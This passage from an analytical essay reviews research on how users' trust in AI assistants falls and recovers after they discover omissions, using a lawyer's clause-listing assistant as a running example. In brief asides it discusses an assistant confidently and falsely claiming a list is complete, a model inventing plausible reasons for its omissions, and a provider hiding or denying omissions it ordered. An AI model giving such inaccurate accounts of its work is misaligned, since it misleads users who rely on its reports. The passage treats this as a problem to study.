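In the speed-dating task, participants who ignored the AI still saw its predictions and, if they were in the feedback group, the results, so they kept receiving evidence that might change their minds. Someone who stops using an assistant at work receives no such evidence. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

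The bias can arise even if everyone draws sensible conclusions from their own experience. Suppose an assistant leaves something out of 10% of its lists, and its users notice every omission. Each user tries five lists and stops using the assistant if two or more are incomplete. About 8% of users will stop, believing that at least 40% of the assistant's lists are incomplete, and they will have no further experience with it to correct that belief.

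Another 59% of users will see five complete lists and may think the assistant never leaves anything out. But they keep using it, so their estimates eventually move towards 10%. Once they have, the average estimate across all users, including those who left, is 12.6%. This average is too pessimistic because the unlucky users left before they could correct their estimates.

Hidden omissions change this result. If users notice only a quarter of the omissions, they see a gap in 2.5% of lists instead of 10%. Fewer than 1% of users then find two gaps in their first five lists and give up, trusting the assistant too little. The rest keep using it and come to trust it too much, because their estimate of the gap rate approaches 2.5% when the true rate is 10%. Continued use corrects undertrust only if users can see the failures, so a lawyer who goes back to the assistant should also check some of its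 lists against the contracts.

The effect can also be limited to one kind of work, for example if the lawyer stops using the assistant for long contracts but keeps using it for other tasks. The lawyer can avoid this with little effort by occasionally testing the assistant on an old contract whose termination clauses they already know, which provides evidence about its omissions without putting a client at risk. A colleague who still uses the assistant is another source of evidence, though they too may be missing most of the omissions.

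### Asking users to supply what is missing

Providers often ask users to report or correct a system's mistakes. This could improve users' judgement by making them look more closely, but it could also make them remember failures more readily than successes. Honeycutt and colleagues tested this in 2020 with their simulated face detector. All 153 participants judged whether the detector had handled each of 90 images correctly. Some also had to correct it by deleting boxes that contained no face and drawing a box around each face it had missed.

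The researchers told the participants who made corrections that their corrections would improve the system, and paused for 45 seconds between rounds to make this believable, but the detector ignored the corrections. Over three rounds, its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. In every case, 18 of the 90 images contained an error.

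Participants who made corrections trusted the detector less and thought it was less accurate than participants who only judged the images, even when its accuracy improved. Both groups had seen the same number of errors, so making corrections lowered people's opinion of the detector without showing them any new failures. The researchers suggest that participants who made corrections remembered the errors better because they spent more time and effort on them.

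Later experiments weaken this finding. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, combined part of the old data with new participants, 107 people in all, and kept the detector's accuracy at 80%. Whether participants believed that the system was learning from them made no difference. According to the abstract, making corrections lowered trust, but in this experiment the effect on trust was not significant, and the effect on perceived accuracy fell just short of significance. However, people who made corrections had a worse impression of how the system had changed over time.

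In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 participants, a program classified passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants corrected its classifications, and others also chose better words. Neither activity affected their trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy. All groups thought the program was improving, although its accuracy remained at 80%.

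Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity, which is only one possible explanation. People can reasonably disagree about which words matter most, but not about whether a face is there. If they are right, choosing words feels like teaching the program, while drawing a box around a missed face feels like fixing its mistake. But participants in the text experiments also corrected the classifications, which were plainly right or wrong, and this didn't reduce their trust either. The tasks also differed in other ways.

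If this explanation is right, adding a missing termination clause should reduce trust more than adding a point to a summary. The effect would probably still be small. It would also apply to people who have to check every output, whereas most users report a problem only when they happen to find one.

Being able to correct a system can also make people more willing to use it. Both papers cite a 2018 experiment in which people were more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A user may therefore consider a system less accurate after correcting it and still prefer it to one that can't be corrected. This may be a good combination for a lawyer who adds the missing clauses to the list and keeps the rest.

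### When a discovery leads to better checking

The clearest evidence that failures can improve people's reliance comes from research on training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants manage a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some participants experienced failures of the aid during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis participants looked at.

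Participants often checked too little before accepting a diagnosis, but those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. When the aid later gave a wrong recommendation, those who followed it tended to have checked least. Seeing failures didn't eliminate the problem, and with 24 participants the size of the benefit is uncertain. The training failures were also harmless, so participants may have found them easier to learn from than a failure that had cost a client money.

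Participants in this study who doubted the aid could check its diagnosis. People choosing between forecasters couldn't check a forecast before the outcome was known, so they could act on doubt only by choosing the human. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two lines of research. A failure can make people more careful if they can verify the next output, but if they can only accept or reject the system, the same doubt is likely to make them use it less.

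By this reasoning, the lawyer has a good chance of relying on the assistant better after the discovery, because the contract is available and the missing clauses suggest where to look, such as the payment schedules. The drivers who discovered the unlisted limits of their cruise control also learned to watch the road in the relevant situations, although their trust kept falling. A client who relies on a summary of a meeting they didn't attend is in a worse position. If the summary turns out to have omitted something and there is no recording, the client can't check the next one and can do little but believe it or ignore it.

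Users are also more likely to undertrust the system if they see no pattern in its omissions or never measure how well the alternative works. A lawyer who goes back to reading contracts alone will seldom learn what they missed, so they may conclude that giving up the assistant solved the problem.

Even for users who can check the output, checking more after discovering an omission helps only if they check where omissions are likely and harmful. A lawyer who rereads every routine renewal for a month and then stops checking has not become better calibrated, even if the average amount of checking over the year seems about right.

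## Does trust come back, and what restores it?

If the lawyer keeps using the assistant, trust could recover because later lists turn out to be complete, or because the provider apologises, explains the failure or promises to prevent another. These often happen together. Anthropic, for example, apologised for its hidden limit and replaced it at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each step helped. Experiments can separate these effects, though the best ones are about trust between people.

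### Good behaviour, promises and apologies

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people play seven rounds of a game about relying on a stranger. In each round, the player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner could return any amount of it. The partner was fictitious and was scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one.

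Before the first two rounds, half of the players received messages in which the partner falsely promised to return $12. Before round 3, players received an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, both or neither. The apology admitted fault and expressed regret, but it didn't explain the behaviour or offer to make up for it.

Passing the money raised the pair's combined earnings from $6 to $18, so average earnings in the study show how often players passed. The long-run figures come from a model that the researchers fitted to the players' choices.

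| Message before round 3 | No lies: rounds 3–6 | No lies: long run | Lies: rounds 3–6 | Lies: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 89% | 36% | 52% |
| Apology | 62% | 92% | 39% | 58% |
| Promise | 86% | 90% | 47% | 60% |
| Both | 79% | 86% | 50% | 73% |

Good behaviour was enough to restore trust when there had been no lies. The promise only sped up recovery. It raised passing by 58 percentage points in round 3, before the partner had returned anything, but by round 6 the difference was 7 points and no longer significant. The apology alone had no significant effect on recovery.

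The lies did lasting damage and made the later promise almost ineffective at first, raising passing in round 3 by only about 7 points. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, which is a strong claim to base on four rounds of good behaviour before the final one. The long-run gap of 37 points between players who had and hadn't received lies has a margin of error of about 33 points. The lies also led players to pass more often in the first two rounds, about 66% of the time compared with about 45% for the others. More of them therefore lost money, which may account for some of the lasting damage.

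Players' trust ratings closely matched their behaviour during the game. Only 24 of the 262 players ever gave the partner a higher trust rating in a round when they kept the money than in one when they passed it. In the final survey, however, among players who hadn't been lied to, those who had received only the promise rated the partner 1.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who had received no message, although the two groups were passing about equally often by round 6. The survey also asked about honesty and integrity, and a partner who keeps a promise has shown more of both.

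The game gave trust an unusually good chance to recover, as Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge. After each round, players learned what their partner had returned or, if the players had kept the money, what the partner would have returned. A lawyer who stops using the assistant learns nothing more about it, and one who continues can't easily tell whether the next list is complete. Even immediate feedback doesn't guarantee recovery. In the earlier betting game with a simulated AI system, participants learned every result, yet their bets remained low after 45 normal answers.

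Knowledge at Wharton illustrates the effect of deception by comparing a friend who forgets to return a rented film with one who also claims to have returned it. The equivalent for the lawyer would be asking the assistant whether the list was complete and getting a confident yes. A language model can give that answer without intending to deceive, but the lawyer may still feel lied to. If so, the false assurance could make trust much harder to restore after an ordinary miss, though nobody appears to have tested this.

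### When an apology works better than a denial

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, found apologies more useful. They asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and showed them a video of a job interview. The recruiter had heard that the applicant once understated a client's income on a tax return, either because she didn't know the tax rules well enough or deliberately, depending on the version of the video. The applicant either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

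An apology generally worked better than a denial when the applicant was accused of incompetence, and a denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. This pattern held for ratings of her integrity, willingness to hire her and willingness to give her responsibilities, but not for ratings of her competence or general willingness to take a risk on her. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that an apology confirms guilt, which matters less for a lapse of skill because competent people also make mistakes. Once someone admits to a deliberate deception, later good conduct can hardly disprove their dishonesty.

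This result is compatible with the finding that apologies had no effect in the money game. The interview study compared an apology with a denial, while the money game compared an apology with no message. The interview apology also included a promise, the only kind of message that helped in the game. The people watching the interview had only heard about an offence, whereas the players had experienced one.

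Neither response repaired trust completely. In a separate pilot, 71 students rated the applicant before and immediately after the accusation. Ratings in the main study were higher than the pilot's ratings after the accusation, but generally lower than those before it.

In a second study, 444 students then learned whether the state accountancy board had found the applicant guilty. Overall, guilty applicants fared better if they had apologised, and innocent ones if they had denied the accusation. But when the board found that she had deliberately filed a false return, having lied about it barely hurt her on most measures.

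That result gives a provider a bad incentive. Once the lawyer has found the clause in the contract, the provider can't credibly deny the omission, but it can deny having ordered it, and the lawyer usually has no way to check. If the interview results carry over to this case, a provider that ordered the omission could expect to gain by denying it and lose little if caught. They may not, because participants in the earlier robot experiment by Sebo and colleagues were especially likely to retaliate when a robot denied responsibility for an integrity failure. Those participants had dealt with the robot themselves, which may have made them less willing to give it the benefit of the doubt.

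### A robot says sorry

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) examines how a robot's apology and expressions affect people's trust in it. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot in a laboratory version of a building site. The robot had to fetch foam bricks for a wall and check how many were left in the storage area. It succeeded once and failed once at each task. It displayed a happy face after each success, and after each failure it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, was as follows:

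| Task | Before use | After success | After failure | After apology | After a short pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 65.3 | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Counting bricks | – | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 61.0 |

Participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the first task and 38% in the second. Some of that recovery might have happened without the apology, as their initial annoyance passed. Measuring how much would have required a group that saw the same failures without an apology, but every participant received one.

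Ratings also recovered most on qualities that matter less when deciding whether to rely on the robot. After the apology in the fetching task, ratings of its friendliness and communication returned to the high 70s. Ratings of its competence and consistency, which had fallen to the low 50s, rose only to the low 60s. This is sensible, since an apology is polite but doesn't show that the robot will bring the right brick next time. Averaging all the questions therefore overstates how much trust in the robot's work recovered.

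Participants' willingness to use the robot again changed more than their trust ratings did. After one failure, 90% said they would give it another chance at a similar task, but only 63% said so after two. Average trust at the end of the two tasks differed by 4 points. The comparison is a little uncertain because the paper plots the tasks as a single sequence but also says their order varied. Willingness is also only a stated intention. Still, a provider that tracked only trust ratings could miss that a third of its users were ready to stop using the system.

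The study doesn't show whether the repair lasted. Each session took 90 to 120 minutes, and the last rating in each task followed a brief pause. All the participants came from one university, and 23 of the 30 were men. Among the five people with the most negative views of robots, trust fell further after the first apology, though five people are too few to establish a pattern. Several pessimistic participants said, reasonably, that quick action would be worth more than an apology on a noisy site with little time.

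Promises may carry over to machines less well than apologies do. The partner in the money game could choose to return $9 every time, so the promise was informative. An assistant that promises in a chat to check more carefully may not remember the promise in the next conversation, and may be unable to keep it even if it does. A promise from the provider is more like a person's, because the provider can change the product.

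### Explanations that restore too much trust

An explanation seems more useful than an apology because the user can learn something from it about future failures. The best-known evidence comes from *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), which reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Participants viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer.

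Participants initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid didn't deserve that trust.

The explanation therefore prevented an overreaction when the aid was reliable, but led people to excuse errors they should have taken seriously when it was unreliable. *Perfection Not Required?* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar result by Ehrlich and colleagues, in which people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation when given a good reason for it. An explanation that raises trust ratings equally for good and bad systems hasn't improved calibration.

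A good explanation of an omission should often lower trust in part of a system's work. In the earlier calculation with clustered omissions, the lawyer's discovery raised the expected omission rate to 11% for long contracts and 2% for everything else. The rate for long contracts rose no further partly because the lawyer still thought the assistant might be nearly complete. Suppose the provider then shows convincingly that the assistant loses track of long contracts but not of other documents. The lawyer should now expect omissions in 20% of lists from long contracts and 1% of other outputs. The explanation does harm if it instead reassures the lawyer enough to go back to trusting every list.

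One way to test an explanation is therefore to see whether users check different things after hearing it. The lawyer can't work out which lists to recheck from "AI can make mistakes", but can from "The assistant may skip clauses inside payment schedules". The explanation also has to be true. Users can't assume it is, particularly if it comes from the assistant itself, because a language model asked why it left out a clause can give a plausible reason whether or not it is the real one.

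### What repair would require after an omission

No experiment appears to have tested how to restore trust after users discover an omission, so the following is inference. A lawyer can see that a wrong notice period has been fixed, but after the assistant adds the two missing termination clauses, the lawyer still doesn't know whether it missed any others.

The assistant can start by supplying the missing items, which also provides some of the compensation that the apology in the money game lacked. But this does little to restore trust if the lawyer found the items first and the assistant merely confirms them. A second search of the contract would be more informative, provided the assistant isn't told what it missed. Suppose this search finds nine clauses, including the original seven. Pólya's formula for two proofreaders then gives an estimated total of 7 × 9 / 7 = 9, which suggests that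 nothing is left. However, the formula assumes independent readers, and two searches by the same model probably have the same blind spots. A search by a different model or a colleague would be better evidence.

The lawyer also needs to know which earlier outputs the fault affected. One or two of the lawyer's 20 earlier lists probably have omissions, but without more information the lawyer can't tell which. If the provider can show that the fault affects only contracts with payment schedules, and four of the 20 have one, the lawyer can recheck those four and perhaps a couple of others to test the claim. If the provider ordered the omission, it would have to disclose the rule and the dates when it applied.

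An honest account of what an AI system left out may reduce trust at first, because it can reveal omissions that users would never have found. A provider that judges its response by satisfaction ratings would therefore have reason to offer a warm apology instead. A better measure is whether users recheck the affected outputs and keep relying on the sound ones.

Finally, the lawyer needs a way to check whether future lists are complete. Interviews by Weisz and colleagues with 11 software engineers suggest why this matters. The engineers tried a tool that translated code from one programming language to another, and several of them found a real error in a loop in its output. They would accept imperfect code if it went through the same review and testing as their colleagues' code. Their trust came from verifying the output, and they didn't need to understand how the model produced it. None of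 them had used such a tool before, so the interviews show what they expected to do.

Checking a list of clauses is harder because the code tool could highlight the words it was least sure of, but a missing clause has no words on the list. An assistant could instead show its decision on every clause in the contract and rank the rejected ones by how close they came to inclusion. If the assistant had been unsure about the two missing clauses, a user who read the 50 closest rejections would find both, whereas a random sample of 50 probably wouldn't include either. The ranking wouldn't help if the assistant had confidently misread them. Where it did help, trust would also recover faster through good performance, because each list in which the user found no omissions would be stronger evidence that the assistant was reliable.

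Recovered trust may also be fragile. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a second violation after a period of good behaviour could do far more harm than the first, though they didn't test it. A second omission is likely even after a real improvement. Suppose a fix reduces the share of incomplete lists from 20% to 2%, and the lawyer still notices only a quarter of them. The lawyer then has a 39% chance of finding another omission within the next 100 lists. If the provider had promised no more omissions, a lawyer who found one would hold the broken promise against it as well as the missing clause, even though incomplete lists had become ten times rarer. The provider would do better to promise something it can control, such as publishing the measured omission rate or rerunning old contracts whenever it finds a fault.

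## Does saying in advance what may be missing prevent the loss?

Suppose the provider had told the lawyer before the first contract that the assistant often skips clauses buried in payment schedules. The assistant would still have missed the two termination clauses, but their omission would have fit what the lawyer already believed about it. When users discover a limit they weren't told about, it contradicts their understanding of the assistant, and they have to work out what else in that understanding is wrong.

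In the earlier calculation, finding one incomplete list raised the expected omission rate for long contracts from 2% to 11%. If the provider had convincingly stated a rate of 20% at the start, the lawyer would have expected 20% both before and after the discovery.

The lawyer wouldn't have ended up with more trust, since 20% is worse than 11%. But with an accurate warning, trust falls at the start, before the lawyer has used the list to advise a client and while there is still time to search the payment schedules. To detect this benefit, a study must measure whether the warning lowered trust at the start and whether people used the warning, as well as how far trust dropped after a failure.

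### Drivers who knew why the car might stop

Researchers at Ulm University published two simulator experiments in 2019 in which a car drove and overtook by itself on a motorway. Drivers played a game on a tablet while the car was in control, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 each time it overtook.

The first experiment, with 31 people, included two kinds of interruption. In a take-over request, the car detects that it is reaching a limit and prompts the driver to steer. In a malfunction, the car fails suddenly. In this experiment, it then gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. Average trust fell from 5.5 to 5.3 after the first take-over request and was back at 5.5 one manoeuvre later. About half of the drivers then experienced a malfunction. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 and recovered just as quickly. Trust also fell after a second take-over request near the end and did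 not recover, but the drivers gave only one more rating after it.

The second experiment, with 47 people, varied what drivers knew beforehand. Some learned only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. Others also learned why this might happen (reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, can confuse the sensors) and experienced a malfunction during practice. Average trust was as follows:

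| Information beforehand | Malfunction | Start of drive | Just before | Just after | One manoeuvre later | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Yes | 4.95 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Detailed | Yes | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Minimal | No | 5.66 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
| Detailed | No | 5.13 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |

(Drivers without a malfunction rated their trust at the same points in the drive.)

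After the malfunction, trust fell by 0.47 points among drivers with minimal information and by 0.08 among those with detailed information. Learning about malfunctions didn't measurably lower initial trust. But each group had only 11 to 13 people, and the researchers tested each group's drop separately, which doesn't establish that the two drops differ.

All drivers in the first experiment had experienced a malfunction during practice, with no explanation of the cause, and their trust still fell by 0.6 points when another occurred. Experiencing a malfunction in practice apparently didn't protect trust by itself, so explaining the cause may have mattered more. This comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in other ways.

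The information prevented only a brief dip in trust, which recovered within one manoeuvre even without it. In the cruise control experiment, by contrast, trust kept falling among drivers given the idealised description. One possible reason for the difference is that the automated car made its failure obvious and dealt with it safely, while the cruise control left the driver to cope. An omission is more like the cruise control's limits, because an assistant that skips a clause gives no warning and leaves the user to deal with the result.

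### An assistant that was wrong half the time

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, come closer to studying omissions. Their assistant highlighted meeting requests in emails so that users could add them to the calendar with a click. They built two versions that each classified 10 of 20 emails correctly. One mostly missed requests, overlooking eight of 13 and wrongly highlighting two other emails. The other mostly raised false alarms, overlooking two of seven requests and wrongly highlighting eight other emails.

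The 325 participants in the final analysis preferred the version with fewer misses to the one with fewer false alarms. They thought it was about 13 percentage points more accurate, and their acceptance of it averaged 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.12 for the other version. The researchers had expected people to prefer fewer false alarms, as many practitioners believe they do.

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the effort of correcting an error explains the preference. A user can ignore a wrong highlight, but has to enter the date and time by hand when the assistant misses a request. This also helps explain why the result differs from the earlier monitoring experiment, in which false alarms did more harm. Participants also had to deal with every email themselves, so they could see the misses. A lawyer who never rereads the contract doesn't see what the assistant missed, and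 might well prefer the version with more misses.

Before the task, some participants saw one of three designs meant to adjust their expectations. The first was a gauge that gave the assistant's accuracy as 50%. The second showed four example sentences with the assistant's verdicts. In one apparent miss, the assistant rated "Can we discuss in the morning?" as unlikely to be a meeting request. The third was a slider that participants could set toward fewer detections, with a note that the assistant might miss some requests, or toward more detections, with more false ones.

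In a separate experiment, the gauge lowered people's expectations of accuracy by about 12 percentage points, but they still expected more than the 50% it showed. People may treat a stated accuracy as one piece of evidence and weigh it against their general impression of such systems.

The designs increased satisfaction and acceptance for the version with many misses, but not detectably for the one with many false alarms. This is probably the best available evidence that preparing users can help when a system leaves things out, but it is somewhat fragile. With both versions combined, acceptance averaged 5.40 with one of the designs and 5.25 with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers looked at the versions separately only after finding that people rated them differently. They also had to exclude participants who saw several designs together, because those groups' acceptance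 had differed before they used the assistant.

### A confident claim and a cautious one

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea in public communication. In November 2020, they asked 328 adults in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. In one version, the representative said the vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. In the other, the representative gave a range of 50% to 70%, explained that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and said the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that, a week later, the most reliable research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer 40%.

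The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. The bad news lowered trust in both, but more among those who had heard the confident version. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.34), so someone from the confident group would lose more trust than someone from the cautious group about 60% of the time. Willingness to be vaccinated followed the same pattern.

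The cautious estimate was also wrong, since 40% is outside its range. A warning may therefore soften a disappointment even if it doesn't predict it exactly, perhaps because it prepares people for the claim to change. But the cautious announcement combined a range, a reason and tentative wording, so the experiment can't show which helped.

The week between the two messages was imaginary, whereas real users may forget a warning before they need it. Participants started with little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic (2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5). Someone who expects caution from officials may react differently when a software company admits that it isn't sure its product works.

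### A week of uncertain estimates

*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) studied 51 gig drivers, who use their own vehicles to carry passengers or make deliveries for platforms such as Uber. For seven days, the drivers used a tool in their real work that recommended when to drive and estimated what they would earn. Each driver saw one of four versions. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 5, and the last two columns are estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

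| Presentation of earnings | Trust before use | Daily trust | Daily reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One figure for the week | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| A figure for each day | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.60 |
| Ranges | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| Ranges with hedged wording | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.59 |

Ranges raised drivers' trust before they had used the tool (*p* = 0.03), probably because drivers saw them as useful information. The researchers had predicted that ranges would lower trust by making possible errors more visible. The hedged version had the same ranges but described what "a driver" would earn on average, while the other versions said what "you" would earn. Drivers' daily trust was lowest for this version, but they relied on it more than on the version with a single weekly figure (*p* = 0.04).

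Dropout makes it hard to tell whether that combination means drivers used the tool with suitable caution, which would be a good result. Eighteen of the 51 drivers left before completing all seven days, and the reliance measure counted leaving as not relying on the tool. If drivers who disliked the single figure left without giving low ratings, that version's trust score would be too high and its reliance score would be low. The *p*-values are also weak evidence because there were only about 13 drivers per version and many comparisons.

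Drivers trusted the tool less on days when they thought they had earned less than it estimated. If ranges reduced the disappointment, drivers who saw them should have lost less trust on those days. The best-fitting model didn't include such an effect, though the study could easily have missed one.

In interviews, three of the four drivers who had seen ranges said they paid at least somewhat more attention to the optimistic figure than to the average. One also lost trust because the pessimistic figure seemed implausibly low. A range can therefore leave users as hopeful as before, or look like an error itself.

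### Labels for hidden defects

In economics, a "market for lemons" is one where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones before buying. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created one with AI systems in *When Life Gives You AI*. Over 30 rounds, 330 participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. In each round, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, the lemons, 15%. Depending on the condition, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons.

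Some participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, participants also saw each system's accuracy in tests. All the good systems had high accuracy, but so did a third of the lemons, whose defect was poor training data. With full disclosure, participants saw both accuracy and data quality and could identify every lemon. The researchers tested full disclosure only in the market with nine lemons.

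Partial disclosure didn't change how often people delegated, but it helped them avoid lemons. In the market with three lemons, it raised average earnings over ten rounds by 36 coins, the equivalent of about 1.2 more correct answers. With six lemons the gain was about 0.8 correct answers, and with nine it was small enough to be due to chance.

The same label deserves much less trust when the market has more lemons. With three lemons, seven of the eight systems with a high score are good. With nine lemons, only one of the four high-scoring systems is good, and someone who picks among them at random will be right about 34% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A provider that truthfully reports a good test result can still mislead users if it leaves out how often such results fail to carry over to real work.

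Full disclosure raised earnings by the equivalent of about three correct answers in ten rounds. Yet participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them about 147 coins on average, the equivalent of roughly five correct answers over the session. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain why participants didn't delegate more.

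The experiment measured delegation rather than trust ratings, and the AI's defects were wrong answers, not omissions. Still, it separates two effects that a single trust score would combine. Disclosure helped people choose between systems, but even with complete disclosure they used AI less than would have been best for them. Similarly, a lawyer who knows two AI assistants' omission rates can choose the better one and still use it too little.

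### What a warning costs

Warning users in advance may lower their trust at the start. In *Set the right expectations*, a page of design advice, Google PAIR accepts that people may trust a prediction less if they know it could be wrong, but argues that they may use the product more in the long term because they are less likely to overtrust it and be disappointed. The evidence for the initial drop in trust is mixed. Batteux and colleagues cite several health studies in which stated uncertainty reduced trust or confidence, but neither they nor the Ulm researchers found such a reduction in their own work.

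A warning that doesn't lower users' initial trust is not necessarily a good sign. If users trusted the system too much, an effective warning should lower their trust. When their trust doesn't fall, they may have already expected the limit, valued the honesty enough to make up for it, or not taken in the warning.

Many people don't take warnings in. When Kocielnik and colleagues asked 150 participants what they had just seen on the previous page, 34 failed the check. In the larger experiment, 75 of 400 failed the attention checks. The researchers excluded these people, so the reported benefits are for participants who paid attention, while a provider also has to serve users who don't.

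Users who do take in a warning may stop believing it, as did the drivers who never encountered the problems they had read about. This is especially likely with omissions, because users can receive incomplete output repeatedly without noticing. Suppose a provider truthfully warns that 15% of lists are incomplete, and the lawyer notices the omission in a quarter of those. The lawyer then has a 47% chance of going through 20 lists without noticing a single omission, and might naturally conclude that the provider was being overcautious.

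A warning can also reduce trust in the person who gives it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI for their work were trusted less than people who didn't. The experiments measured trust in the users of AI, such as professors and analysts, not in the AI systems, so they bear more on whether the lawyer should tell the client that an AI assistant compiled the list than on whether the provider should warn the lawyer.

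Their last experiment compared disclosure with exposure by somebody else, and exposure reduced trust more. This result favours disclosure only if exposure is likely enough. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure, keeping quiet loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. Similarly, a provider whose users notice only one omission in four has an incentive not to warn them, unless a discovery reduces trust at least four times as much as a warning would. This calculation includes only the trust that the provider or the lawyer would lose, not the omission's effect on the client.

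### A general warning or a note about this list

A specific note would be about a particular list, for example "I could not read pages 41 to 44" or "This list leaves out clauses inside payment schedules", unlike a general notice that "AI can make mistakes".

Suppose 15 of 100 lists are incomplete and the assistant attaches a note to 30 of them, including 12 of the incomplete ones. A lawyer who carefully checks those 30 lists will find 12 with omissions. With only a general warning, the lawyer would have to check about 80 lists to find as many.

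How specific a note can be depends on why the item is missing. A provider that ordered the assistant to withhold certain clauses knows the rule and can disclose it. If the assistant ran out of room, the software can report where the list stopped. But an assistant that overlooked a clause usually doesn't know the clause exists, so at best it can point to the parts of the contract where it is most likely to have missed something.

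Researchers have mostly tested information more general than a statement of what may be missing. The email assistant's gauge showed overall accuracy, and the Ulm drivers learned about one kind of failure and its cause. The gig drivers saw a range for each estimate, which is more specific, but a range shows how far off a number may be, not what is missing. In the code translation interviews, Weisz and colleagues told all 11 engineers that the output "may be imperfect", so the study had no unwarned group for comparison.

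No experiment appears to have compared a general warning with a note about what a particular output left out. The experiment proposed earlier, in which some users see the gap marked, could make this comparison by adding a group that gets only a general warning.

Such an experiment should include some incomplete outputs without a note. In the example, three of the 70 lists without a note are incomplete, but the absence of a note gives the lawyer more reason to assume that a list is complete. If one of these lists lacks a clause, finding the gap contradicts what the lawyer had learned about both the notes and the assistant. Specific notes could therefore prevent the loss of trust for gaps they mention but increase the loss for gaps they miss. A provider could reduce that risk by stating how often lists without a note are incomplete, which is about 4% here.
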